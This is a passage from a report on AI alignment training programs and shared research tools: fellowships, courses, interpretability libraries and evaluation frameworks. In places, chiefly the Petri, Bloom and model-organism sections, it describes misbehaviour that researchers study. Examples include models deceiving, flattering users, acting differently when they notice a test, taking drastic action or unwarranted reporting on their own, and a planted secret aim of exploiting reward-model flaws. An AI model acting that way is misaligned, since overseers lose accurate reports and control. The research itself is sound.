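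Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training, formed more slowly. Its director, Jesse Hoogland, became interested in the subject as a fellow in the same period and then helped organize two conferences on it. The conferences led to a research agenda and then to the organization. The phage group also used meetings to hold a new line of research together. In the 2024 survey, one founder guessed that a similar agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

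Alumni from several MATS cohorts have founded organizations, but MATS publishes the testimonials of people who succeeded, and founders may overstate how much the program helped them. In the 2024 survey, 63% of alumni said they had met a research collaborator through MATS, although 15% had made none of the kinds of connection that MATS asked about.

Alumni also come back to teach, as phage students did. Alex Cloud was a fellow in the summer of 2024 and became Turner's co-mentor in the following cohort. Arthur Conmy was a fellow under Neel Nanda, now works at Google DeepMind, and has mentored his own stream. If each generation of mentors trains part of the next, MATS can keep growing without depending on a few founders. Training mentors this way may also pass on the founders' blind spots, since new mentors tend to know most about the research they were trained in.

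### When the mentor's employer is the host

Some AI companies, including Anthropic, run their own fellowships. Turner and Cloud report that several of their former fellows went on to Anthropic's. A company can have fellows work near their mentors and use the same tools as them, while an independent program has to arrange this separately for each stream.

In two MATS streams, the mentors share an employer. The one at the Alignment Research Center is the closest to a fellowship run by the host, although the center is a nonprofit. Fellows there often work on several projects, sometimes with more than one mentor. They can ask whoever is in the office, so a busy mentor is less of a problem.

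In the Anthropic stream, mentors share an application process and computing infrastructure, and often supervise projects together. Researchers first pitch projects to the fellows, who try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. From the second week, each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions, and some projects also have co-mentors. Fellows meet their mentors weekly, and some teams also meet daily without them. Shared tools and a second mentor should help when something goes wrong, but on most days the published schedule includes no time with a senior researcher.

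The drawback of a company host is that it can influence which questions fellows study. A fellow who hopes for a job there has a reason to avoid results that would embarrass the company, and mentors may favor projects that suit its products. MATS has some of the same problem, since many of its mentors work at the same companies. But MATS says its summer 2026 pitch session included researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organizations. A fellow there could at least compare what several employers thought was important and meet people who had no stake in any of them.

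### Grades and the case for a common opening course

| Feature | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core method | Partial | Fellows share deadlines, seminars and workshops, but learn their research methods within streams |
| Standard experimental system | Absent | Each project chooses its own models, data and measurements |
| Hands-on practice | Partial | Empirical fellows run experiments, but many in theory and policy do not |
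| Mentor in residence | Partial | Nearly all fellows meet a mentor weekly, but only some work alongside one |
| Cohort bonds | Present | Alumni of several cohorts have founded organizations, published together and returned as mentors |

The first grade would be the easiest for MATS to change, by teaching all fellows the same techniques before they split into streams. The fellow who had never used a GPU shows why that might help. If dozens of people in each cohort separately work out how to run many experiments at once, keep records and avoid common errors, the program loses weeks of research to problems that someone nearby has already solved. Fellows who had learned the same basic methods could also check each other's work more easily.

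ARENA could serve as this opening course, but few fellows seem to take both. Clay found only seven people who had gone directly between the two programs. The true number is probably higher, because people often leave shorter courses off their profiles.

Nanda's stream already has an opening phase. Under the summer 2026 schedule that Ha (2025) circulated, about 32 people would spend five weeks online in February and March, and about eight would continue to the 12-week research phase in June. In earlier rounds, the first three weeks were part-time, with talks, reading and projects of a few days each. Participants then did full-time research in pairs for two weeks, and Nanda chose whom to keep mainly by the results. Of the people he didn't choose in the summer 2025 round, five found other MATS mentors, and he helped eight to ten write papers about their projects.

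This phase is closer to an extended audition than to the phage course, because participants choose what to study. But it shows that an opening course can happen online, months in advance, without using any of the weeks in Berkeley.

MATS has had less success teaching everyone the same material. Earlier cohorts followed a general alignment curriculum before their research began. In winter 2023–24, MATS replaced it with seven weekly opt-out discussions of AI strategy. The median fellow attended four. More than half wanted fewer sessions, and MATS decided to make the next round opt-in. Some fellows already knew the material, and others resented losing half a day as deadlines approached. But we can't infer from discussions about where AI was heading how fellows would react to practical training that sped up their own experiments.

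The variety of streams is a more serious objection to common teaching. A fellow who writes proofs gains nothing from a week of practice with GPUs, and a policy researcher gains little. Even empirical streams may need different skills, and in a 10-week program each week of common teaching takes up a tenth of the research time. Variety also protects the field against the kind of neglect that lysogeny suffered. If one agenda turns out to be mistaken, not all fellows will have been trained in it.

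But fellows can learn to run experiments in the same way even when their mentors disagree about what to study. MATS could answer most of these objections with a short online course for the empirical track, held before the program starts. The course would be optional for anyone who passes a practical test, and it would not change mentors' agendas or take time from the residential weeks. MATS could try it with a random half of the empirical fellows in one cohort, then compare how long each half takes to get a first result that their mentor trusts.

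## PIBBSS and the Iliad courses: recruiting from other disciplines

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) expects its fellows to arrive with their own research methods, whereas MATS fellows mostly learn theirs from mentors. Nora Ammann and a co-founder known as TJ started it in 2021 because they thought people who study brains, ecosystems, markets or laws already understand things about intelligent behavior that alignment researchers need. A newer organization, Iliad, also recruits from other disciplines, but it offers mathematicians and physicists a month of classes first.

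### How the fellowship works

Most PIBBSS fellows are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and a few are professors. They can apply without a project, because PIBBSS helps them develop one and find a mentor during the interviews. The first cohort, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. PIBBSS counted about five philosophers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, four people from physics and complex systems, three biologists, two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. It also hoped to attract legal and political theorists but had little success that year.

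Fellows in 2022 could work from anywhere, with an optional office in Prague. In 2023 they spent the second half of the program together in Prague. Ammann and Nešić, who ran that year's fellowship, thought this had helped both research and motivation. They also began asking fellows to report at the start, middle and end on their goals, their progress and how the project might fail. In 2024 the whole three-month program was held at LISA, the shared London office that ARENA uses.

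PIBBSS started two cohorts in 2026. The summer cohort ran in London from June to September, and PrincInt offered fellows $4,000 a month plus help with housing. The first winter cohort began in Cape Town in November and will finish in February 2027. PIBBSS (2026) planned for about 20 researchers, with $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. Its list of relevant fields now includes linguistics and media studies.

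### Importing a method instead of teaching one

Physicists were beginners in the phage course. They learned the same technique as everyone else, along with its blind spots, but most of what they knew about physics was of little use during those three weeks.

PIBBSS tries to use what participants know from their own disciplines from the first day. Neuroscientists have ways of describing how large groups of nerve cells represent things, and some of these might work on artificial neural networks. If so, alignment researchers would gain a tool they might never have built themselves. Professors may also find it easier to join a field that can use their expertise than one where they would have to start again as beginners.

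Researchers recruited from other disciplines risk drawing false analogies between their field and AI. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behavior of army ants, spent the 2023 fellowship testing what groups of language models might do that a single, more powerful model could not. Unlike language models, ants evolved to live in colonies, so patterns in their behavior may not hold for models. Another fellow from that year, quoted anonymously, concluded that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some may be useless for interpretability.

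The 2022 cohort gives some idea of when importing ideas from other disciplines works. Nine of its projects dealt with the theory of agency, complex systems or digital minds, and about half of these gained momentum. Philosophers and physicists already ask similar questions, so they could use their existing vocabulary. Another five tried to apply outside ideas to the foundations of current machine learning. Their results were more uneven, mentors were less excited, and the projects that did well tended to have fellows who already knew machine learning.

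Five projects is a small sample, and the organizers were judging their own program, but the pattern makes sense. An evolutionary biologist who doesn't know how models are trained can't easily tell which parts of evolution have a counterpart in training. Fellows who want to use a method from their own field in research on current models probably need to learn that research's techniques too. For many of them, the first weeks of ARENA would be good preparation.

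PIBBSS drew a similar conclusion. It planned more teaching on machine learning and later paired theorists with experienced engineers. One was Adam Shai, a neuroscientist in its longer affiliate program, who used computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, to study language models' internal activity. In a funding request, PIBBSS said engineering help had significantly improved the quality and pace of his experiments. Shai later founded Simplex, a research organization that continues this work.

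Some supporters worried that PIBBSS would go too far in this direction. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Ryan Kidd, who works at MATS, explained a $25,000 donation. He thought MATS mostly trained "Iterators", who advance established lines of research, and that the field also needed "Connectors", who link theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines. He wanted PIBBSS to remain a home for strange ideas and thought a turn toward mainstream interpretability would be a mistake. He also admitted that he didn't know how to evaluate such speculative research. This is a serious problem with importing methods from other disciplines, because few people in the field can tell whether someone is using a new method well.

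Ammann replied that she had not been entirely happy with the research from the first two years. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because no experiment forced the theorists to make them concrete. She therefore wanted 10–15% of fellows to do empirical machine learning, partly to improve the theorists' conversations. Adam Scholl, another commenter, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had relied on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, answered that Carnot and Shannon had surely benefited from the industrial advances around them.

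Scholl is right that some important theories took years to test. But a fellow has only three months, and Kidd thought that Connectors ideally need one to two years of training. An early experiment may be the only way to find out that an analogy is wrong before the fellowship ends.

### A lawyer, a mathematician and a biomedical researcher

Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, joined the 2023 cohort to study how courts could make AI companies pay for the risks they create. Some of these risks are uninsurable, and no company could pay for a catastrophe afterwards, so the threat of an ordinary lawsuit does too little to prevent one. Weil proposes combining strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, with punitive damages, which can exceed the harm in a given case. His paper came out in 2024, and Vox covered it.

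Weil kept his university post, continued to work on law and AI safety, and joined PIBBSS's board. His project is importing in its simplest form. Because the question was legal, he had to understand the risks but never had to train a model.

Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, took part in 2024. He worked on singular learning theory, which studies how models learn when many different parameter settings produce the same behavior. The theory uses a quantity from Bayesian statistics, the free energy, to score how well a model accounts for *n* observations. Lower is better, and for large *n* it is approximately:

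F(*n*) ≈ *nL* + λ ln *n*

Here *L* is the average loss at the model's best setting, and λ measures the model's complexity. An ordinary model with *d* parameters has λ = *d*/2. A model that predicts *y* as *a* × *b* × *x* has two parameters, so the ordinary rule gives λ = 1. But when the true slope is zero, every setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 fits equally well, and the correct value is λ = 1/2. Counting parameters therefore makes the model look about twice as complex as it is. Neural networks have a huge amount of this kind of redundancy.

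The formula leaves out smaller terms, and Liokumovich derived some of them. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2024 fellowship says he planned to keep collaborating with researchers in the area and might supervise doctoral students on AI safety. PIBBSS doesn't seem to have reported whether he did either.

Matthew Clarke moved from biomedical research to interpretability in the same cohort. He studied sparse autoencoders, tools that split a language model's internal activity into "features". Ideally each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as legal language. Interpreting features one at a time is simplest, but it works best if they turn on independently. If they did, two features that are each active on 1% of tokens would both be active on 0.01%. Clarke found instead that their co-occurrence is heavy-tailed, meaning that a small number of combinations turn up far more often than the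 rest. Researchers may have to interpret the features in these combinations as groups.

Clarke was preparing the work for publication when PIBBSS wrote its retrospective, which counts him as having moved into AI safety. In it, PIBBSS credits his scientific rigor but doesn't mention any technique from biomedicine. His project is therefore better evidence for recruiting experienced scientists than for importing their methods.

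### What PIBBSS has published about outcomes

PIBBSS has written retrospectives on its first three cohorts, and each reports different things.

| Cohort | Fellows | Main figures from the organizers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 6–10 made interesting progress on promising research; the program had a significant effect on 12, many of whom had known little about AI risk |
| 2023 | 18 | Average research experience rose by about three years; the organizers name places where alumni went but give no count |
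| 2024 | 12 | Six of eight mentors rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10 |

At least two projects from the early cohorts became conference papers in 2024, one on how agents learn social norms and another on motivation in reinforcement learning. In 2022, though, many fellows had little to show by the end of the summer. The organizers suspected this was partly because fellows who needed journal papers for their academic careers had less reason to post early results where alignment researchers would read them. This is a drawback of recruiting people who already have careers elsewhere. The organizers intended the reports and the closing symposium to help, and thought they did.

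PIBBSS now reports more than 73 alumni, some with jobs at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, but gives no percentages. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* found only 31 of them on LinkedIn and didn't publish a separate retention rate for them. Of the 31, eight (26%) had done another AI safety fellowship, five of them before PIBBSS. The average for the nine programs in the dataset was slightly lower, at 21.5%. The difference means little with so few people, but these figures are not evidence that PIBBSS recruits from further outside the field than other fellowships do.

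PIBBSS could easily improve on this by publishing what each of its 20 fellows from 2022 is working on now, more than four years after they finished. Job titles alone would be misleading, because someone like Weil can contribute for years without leaving a law school. A list of what fellows have written about AI safety since the program would be more informative, especially alongside a similar list for applicants who narrowly missed a place.

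### From a joint residency to the Iliad courses

Iliad, which began in May 2025, supports applied mathematics for alignment. It ran a six-week residency with PIBBSS at LISA in January and February 2026. PIBBSS and Iliad (2025) listed 35 possible projects in their call for applicants with research experience in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. Each resident was to write a research proposal, and Iliad would help them look for 6 to 24 months of funding. Neither organization appears to have reported how many proposals were funded.

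Iliad's *Announcing* post introduced two programs to replace the residency. The Iliad Intensive is a taught course, and the Iliad Fellowship offers about three months of mentored research. Iliad ran the Fellowship's first summer with PrincInt. Doing well in the Intensive improves a participant's chance of getting into the Fellowship.

The Intensive normally lasts four weeks, with about six and a half hours of study a day. It has more mathematics and less coding than ARENA. The syllabus that Iliad (2026) released after the first course, in April, has 19 one-day modules.

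| Part of the course | Days | Subjects | An example of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | What to align AI systems with, current practice, learning goals from human choices | Show when human comparisons yield the right objective |
| Learning | 5 | Why deep learning works, singular learning theory, training dynamics, tracing behavior to training data | Compare ways to estimate the influence of one training example |
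| Abstractions and interpretability | 4 | Engineering skills, interpretability, computational mechanics, whether different agents form the same concepts | Train a sparse autoencoder |
| Agency | 4 | Reinforcement learning, ideal agents, agent foundations, world models | Prove that a learning algorithm converges |
| Safety guarantees and their limits | 3 | Debate between AI systems, hidden messages and backdoors, proofs about networks | Prove how large a class of problems debate can settle |

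The day on learning goals from human choices shows how the mathematics bears on practice. Developers often train a language model by asking people which of two answers they prefer and turning the choices into a score, the reward, which the model then learns to increase. To get from choices to rewards, one needs an assumption about how people choose. A common one, Boltzmann rationality, says that people usually pick the better answer and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is:

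P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

where *r*A and *r*B are the rewards. Solving for the difference gives *r*A − *r*B = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)). If nine people in ten choose A, its reward is higher by ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

Participants learn that this procedure leads to the right objective if the assumption holds, and then study how real people violate it. If A is a computer program with a serious flaw that most people can't see, nine in ten may still choose it, and the calculation will still put it 2.2 ahead. Collecting more choices from the same people would make the result more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

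### Whether theorists now have a core method

The Intensive is the closest equivalent to the phage course for alignment theorists, but it teaches a common vocabulary more than a common procedure. Phage students were to do three versions of the one-step growth experiment in three weeks. Participants in the Intensive spend one day on singular learning theory, and the materials describe the two opening days on learning as quick overviews. Graduates should be able to follow a talk on most branches of the theory and choose one to study further. This breadth is closer to what the early Les Houches summer schools offered physicists.

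Iliad (2026) also concedes, in a post recruiting teachers, that staff schedules have often decided the order of the modules, even though some modules build on others. The day on tracing behavior to training data uses ideas from singular learning theory, and the first day on learning prepares students for the four that follow. Almost none of the April modules existed more than two days before they were taught. Iliad also intends to vary the modules from one course to the next, so graduates of different courses may not have studied the same material.

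Writing down a core has another risk when the theory is unsettled, because a standard course will spread a mistake faster than scattered reading would. The materials explained that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose out through a series of trades. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can charge it a little for each swap and bring it back to where it started. The materials concluded that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it were maximizing some measure of value. A reader, who wasn't neutral because he or she had written one of the critical posts, objected that this doesn't follow and that the debate had mostly gone against it. But most newcomers can't tell which claims in a syllabus experts still dispute.

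Iliad has published testimonials but no tests of what participants learned and no figures on what they did next. It acknowledges that the teaching was uneven and that some participants weren't convinced by the choice of topics. Demand has still grown quickly. According to Iliad, 16 of 40 applicants took the April course, about 37 people took the three-week August version in Berkeley, and applications per course rose tenfold between April and September. This growth is better evidence of interest in the subject, and of Iliad's outreach, than of the quality of the teaching.

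The most promising thing about the syllabus is that some of it came from other fields. Computational mechanics, which Shai was still trying out on language models at PIBBSS in 2024, now has its own day in the Intensive, where participants examine the evidence for it themselves. Similarly, Delbrück, a physicist, had helped develop the one-step growth experiment six years before he taught it to newcomers in the phage course. A field can import methods through a few experienced outsiders, see which ones work, and then teach those to everyone else. PIBBSS and Iliad could do this deliberately, with PIBBSS accepting that most imported methods will fail and Iliad waiting until a method has produced results before giving it a day.

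### Grades for PIBBSS and Iliad

| Feature | PIBBSS fellowship | Iliad Intensive |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core method | Partial: fellows share introductory reading and talks, but use the methods of their own fields | Present: each cohort studies mostly the same modules |
| Standard experimental system | Absent: each project chooses its own materials | Partial: participants share coding exercises, but outside groups have no agreement to use them |
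| Hands-on practice | Partial: some fellows run experiments, while others write proofs or legal arguments | Present: everyone does some coding and experiments |
| Mentor in residence | Partial: most fellows work closely with a mentor, who may be based elsewhere | Partial: specialists teach their own subjects, often for a day or two |
| Cohort bonds | Partial: a few alumni have organized workshops, written together or joined the board | Absent: the first cohort finished only in the spring |

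The two "present" grades for the Intensive are generous, because participants can choose between proofs and programming on the reinforcement learning day, and experiments take up only a few days of the month. Cohort bonds are the feature of PIBBSS that could improve soonest. The 2024 fellows wanted a closer cohort, and a tight budget had forced PIBBSS to cancel that year's closing retreat, but the Cape Town program includes one.

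The Iliad Fellowship is harder to assess because Iliad hasn't published how often fellows see their mentors or how many of them run experiments. The fellowship has no standard experimental system. Fellows only partly share a core method, since some have taken the Intensive and Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) post invited the autumn cohort to drop in on its lectures. Fellows now also help teach the Intensive, which should give them a better grasp of the common material.

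The first Fellowship also had early problems, and Iliad didn't decide what fellows should produce until partway through the summer. Iliad still added three more cohorts, starting in October, November and December, because it expects powerful AI soon and wants to bring people into the field quickly (Iliad, 2026). If it is right, waiting a year to perfect the program would be a mistake. But with a new cohort starting every month, Iliad has little time to learn from one before it selects the next, so it should at least record what each fellow produces.

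## Open models and software that alignment researchers share

None of the alignment programs has a full standard experimental system, but researchers across the field use much of the same software, and many use models from the same few open-weight families. Phage workers were in a similar position before the treaty, when they shared a way of counting phages but studied different ones.

### TransformerLens: reading and changing a model's internals

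The software that runs a language model normally throws away the numbers computed on the way to a prediction. TransformerLens, the library that ARENA participants use to find induction heads, keeps those numbers and lets researchers change them. One common experiment has four steps:

1. Run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and store the output of every component.
2. Do the same with "The Colosseum is in the city of".
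3. Run the first sentence again, but replace one component's output with the one stored from the second sentence.
4. Check the prediction. If it moves from "Paris" toward "Rome", that component helps carry the information about which landmark the sentence mentions.

For years, TransformerLens's developers had to rewrite each new model design inside the library, so it lagged behind the models people wanted to study. They sought funding for a redesign through Manifund, a site for charitable grants. Larson (2026) announced the redesigned version that April in *TransformerLens 3.0*. It works directly with the model code from Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts most open-weight models. It supports 48 designs and 9,000 models, while version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen families.

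Larson, a software engineer, became the main maintainer only in February 2026, when his predecessor needed to step back. Many other people contribute code, but the library, which ARENA teaches to every cohort, still depends heavily on one or two of them.

Version 3.0 also changed a default that affects comparisons. Earlier versions adjusted a model's weights on loading, in ways that made the internals easier to study but left the predictions alone. One adjustment shifts the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens so that they average zero. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 5, 3 and 1. After the adjustment the scores are 2, 0 and −2. The model's probability for the first token is the same either way:

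e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + e³ + e¹) = e² ÷ (e² + e⁰ + e⁻²) ≈ 0.87

Version 3.0 makes these adjustments only if the user asks for them. Two groups could therefore study the same model with the same library and agree about its prediction, but one could report a score of 5 and the other a score of 2 for the same measure.

### Inspect: running evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a framework for evaluating models. A researcher supplies a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets how the model attempts them (its prompt and tools, for instance) and a "scorer" that grades the results, sometimes using another model. Inspect then runs the same test on any number of models and logs what happened.

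The AI Security Institute made Inspect public in May 2024. By mid-2026 more than 240 people had contributed to it, and a companion collection held over 200 ready-made evaluations, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then dropped its own framework and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, which evaluates AI agents, built its own cloud platform on it. The institute has reason to quote satisfied users, but Apollo's decision to drop its own framework is stronger evidence of Inspect's usefulness than praise.

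ARENA teaches Inspect in its evaluations week. The institute's playbook covers what a course can't easily teach, such as where to run code that an AI agent might use to do damage. Until now, most teams have had to work this out for themselves.

### Petri and Bloom: automated audits

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to test how models behave in long simulated conversations. An audit goes like this:

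1. The researcher writes a "seed instruction", a plain description of a situation to explore. The model might be an agent at a company, for example, and come across evidence of fraud.
2. An auditor model plans the scenario and acts it out with the target, the model under test. It plays the users and makes up the documents and tools that the target seems to have.
3. The auditor responds to what the target does, and can rewind the conversation to try something else.
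4. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts.

One early set of audits tested whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative. Models sometimes did so even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Researchers changed one detail of the scenario at a time and found that models were less likely to report when their instructions gave them less freedom to act.

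Bloom, also from Anthropic, examines one behavior in more depth. The researcher describes the behavior. Bloom then generates many scenarios meant to bring it out, runs them and scores how strongly the behavior appears.

Petri has spread quickly. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. In August 2026, Anthropic also used it to check whether safety methods developed by AI agents still worked outside the benchmarks the agents had trained on. Petri came out of two alignment programs, MATS and Anthropic's own fellowship, and MATS fellows were among its first users. One of ARENA's newer exercises has participants build a small version from scratch.

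In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic said it wanted to keep Petri independent of any AI lab so that people across the industry would see its results as "neutral and credible".

This concern was reasonable, since Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score of the 14 models tested in the first published results, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. The result may well have been right, but a competitor had little reason to accept a test that Anthropic controlled. The current version of the tool is Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, also founded Meridian Labs. This connection should make the two projects easier to combine, but it also means that more of the field's evaluation software depends on one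 organization.

### The models that researchers choose

The best available count of models comes from a neighboring field, natural language processing, which studies how computers handle human language. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, extracted every model used in 74,029 papers from that field, of which 22,883 used at least one open-weight language model. The table shows the five leading developers, whose shares add up to more than 100% because many papers use several models.

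| Developer | Best-known open-weight family | Papers | Share of papers with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama | 15,126 | 66% |
| Alibaba | Qwen | 8,788 | 38% |
| Mistral AI | Mistral | 5,359 | 23% |
| Google | Gemma | 4,372 | 19% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 3,815 | 17% |

Llama leads partly because the count includes several years of older papers. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes Qwen taking over as the default choice in 2025. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, found the same trend in scientific papers that use a single model family. Qwen and DeepSeek gained, while use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026.

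Habits also differ by country. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of the 2026 papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. If only habit determines which models researchers share, they may end up with one set in China and another elsewhere.

Small models are the most popular. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights made up 44% of the open-weight mentions for which Dong and colleagues could identify a size. Memory is probably one reason. Storing a weight usually takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes and one with 70 billion needs about 140. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) is typical of interpretability papers in using small models. It uses TransformerLens to examine how 12 models from the Qwen, Gemma and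 Llama families count the characters in words. The largest has 9 billion weights, and the experiments ran on a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

Findings about small models may not hold for the larger ones that people use. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), which presents another system for studying model internals, surveyed 184 papers and recorded the largest model in each. The gap in size between the models used in research and those available to the public grew from 2.7-fold in 2019–2020 to 10.3-fold in 2024.

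#### Models with a known history

Researchers can inspect the weights of most open-weight models but not the data used to train them. A few model families include both. The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo with its training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, does the same for an older family, Pythia.

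Researchers can use the training data to investigate where a behavior came from. If OLMo repeats a false claim, they can search the data for the same words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a tool called OLMoTrace that does this. The checkpoints show when a behavior appeared, which researchers can't see from the finished weights alone. The survey reports that induction heads form abruptly during training, just as models get much better at using earlier parts of a text.

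OLMo and Pythia would therefore make good standard materials, and TransformerLens supports both. But none of the five developers in the table releases its full training data, so a field that standardized on OLMo or Pythia would lose some of the convenience of using the same models as everyone else.

#### Models that can disappear

Closed models are even harder to standardize on. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found that researchers used them almost exclusively by sending in text and reading the replies. The developer can also withdraw them. Of the papers in Dong and colleagues' sample that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34.3% used at least one that the company had shut down by June 2026. Early phage research had the same problem with lost viruses. Only 14% of mentions of these closed models gave an exact version. A downloaded open-weight model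 stays the same as long as someone keeps the file.

### Why a shared tool is not a shared system

Petri's history shows how results can stop being comparable even when everyone uses the same tool. The October 2025 tests used 111 seed instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more and revised many of the old ones. Each target model went through all 181 scenarios twice, once with each of two auditors, which made 362 conversations. Three judge models scored each conversation, for 1,086 scores.

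Anthropic warned that these scores are "primarily meaningful in relative (rather than absolute) terms", because they depend on how many scenarios give a model the opportunity to misbehave. Suppose that 22 of the original 111 scenarios tempt a model to deceive someone, and that it scores 0.5 for deception in those and 0 in the rest. If only 2 of the 70 new scenarios offer the same temptation, its average changes as follows:

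before: (22 × 0.5) ÷ 111 ≈ 0.099

after: (24 × 0.5) ÷ 181 ≈ 0.066

The score falls by a third, although the model hasn't changed at all.

Anthropic saw an effect of this kind when it made the scenarios more realistic. It tested ten models with and without the changes, and several took drastic action on their own initiative less often in the new version. The transcripts suggested that this was probably because the opportunities for such action now came later in the conversation, among mundane details, and some models missed them. Anyone who compared the old scores with the new ones could have mistaken the drop for better behavior.

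Revising the scenarios still made sense because models that notice they are being tested may behave better than usual. The changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed such awareness by a median of 47%. Petri 3.0 can go further by testing a model with the same instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. Each improvement makes the audit more informative, but new results can't be compared with older ones unless someone reruns the audit on the older models.

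Comparisons within the January results are much more reliable, because every target faced the same scenarios, auditors and judges. Separate research groups would have to agree on all of these, and on the exact version of the target and its settings, to make their results equally comparable. They would also need a plan for replacing the auditors and judges, because those used in January were all closed models that their developers could withdraw.

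Interpretability has a similar problem with measurements. Barez and colleagues note that researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct a model's internal activity, circuits by how much of a behavior they reproduce, and steering methods by how far they change the output. All three can be used to steer a model, but researchers can't tell from the usual scores which steers best. The survey lists several benchmarks that set common tasks, including MIB for circuits and AxBench for steering. These benchmarks are closer to a standard experimental system than a software library is, because they specify what to measure.

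Fine-tuning is another source of variation. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), interpretability results on models trained to have known faults depend strongly on the training method. The next section covers this problem.

Even when two groups use the same models, checking a result can take a lot of work. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study of what models do when a prompt contradicts a fact they have learned. It used TransformerLens and the original two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, before moving on to Llama 3.1 8B. Testing the original models first was the right order, because a different result on Llama alone could have come from the model or from a mistake in the copied experiment. The original code was spread over several versions, and many of the scripts needed major changes before they would run.

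### How to count the models in alignment papers

Nobody appears to have published a count of which models recent alignment papers use. Besides the language-processing count, the closest source is *Modelpedia* (2026), which catalogs 1,026 findings about AI models from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The most studied language models in the catalog were the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. But the catalog covers AI models in general, and many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong instead of at conferences.

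Someone could make a proper count in a few weeks by combining two existing designs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a plan to sample at least 30 alignment papers at random from four areas, including interpretability and safety evaluation, and to have each paper coded twice. Thirty would be too few for this purpose. If half of the papers in a random sample of 30 used Llama, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way:

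1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.18

With 400 papers it would be about 5 points. Reading that many by hand would be slow, but Dong and colleagues had a language model extract the names from each paper's full text. When they checked 100 papers by hand, the extraction was 94.6% accurate. A second language model agreed with the first 96.7% of the time.

The count should record the exact version of each model and what the researchers used it for. If researchers study Llama's internals and use GPT to grade the answers, their paper depends on both models, but in different ways. The count should also include the software, the prompts and any fine-tuning data.

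The most useful result would be the chance that two papers picked at random study exactly the same model. Counting papers that share only a model family can overstate this chance. Suppose that each paper studies one model, and that 40% choose a Llama model, 30% a Qwen, 20% a Gemma and the rest a model no other paper uses. The chance that two papers share a family is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.29. If each family has five equally popular versions, the chance that they share an exact model is 0.29 ÷ 5, or about 6%. Two papers on different versions from the same family would be like two laboratories working on different phages, one on T2 and the other on T4.

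## Model organisms and the case for an agreed set

Alignment researchers are developing methods to detect faults that a model hides. These methods are hard to test on ordinary models, because when a method finds nothing, researchers can't tell whether it missed a fault or there was none. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this as a reason for planting faults. A model organism is a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known fault. They can give it to investigators who don't know the fault and see whether the investigators find it.

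The term "model organism" comes from biology, where it usually means an ordinary fly, worm or mouse that many laboratories share. In alignment research, a model organism is more like a mouse bred to develop a disease, and many research groups make their own.

### Planting a fault and hiding it

In 2025 Anthropic ran an "auditing game" in which four teams of people investigated a model with a secret aim. Three of the teams discovered it. The model was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, so outsiders could not download it. That December, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a replication that anyone can study, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They worked in four steps:

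1. Choose a fault. The organism's secret aim is to exploit flaws in the reward model, the system that scores its answers during training, even when this makes the answers worse. The researchers used 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish.
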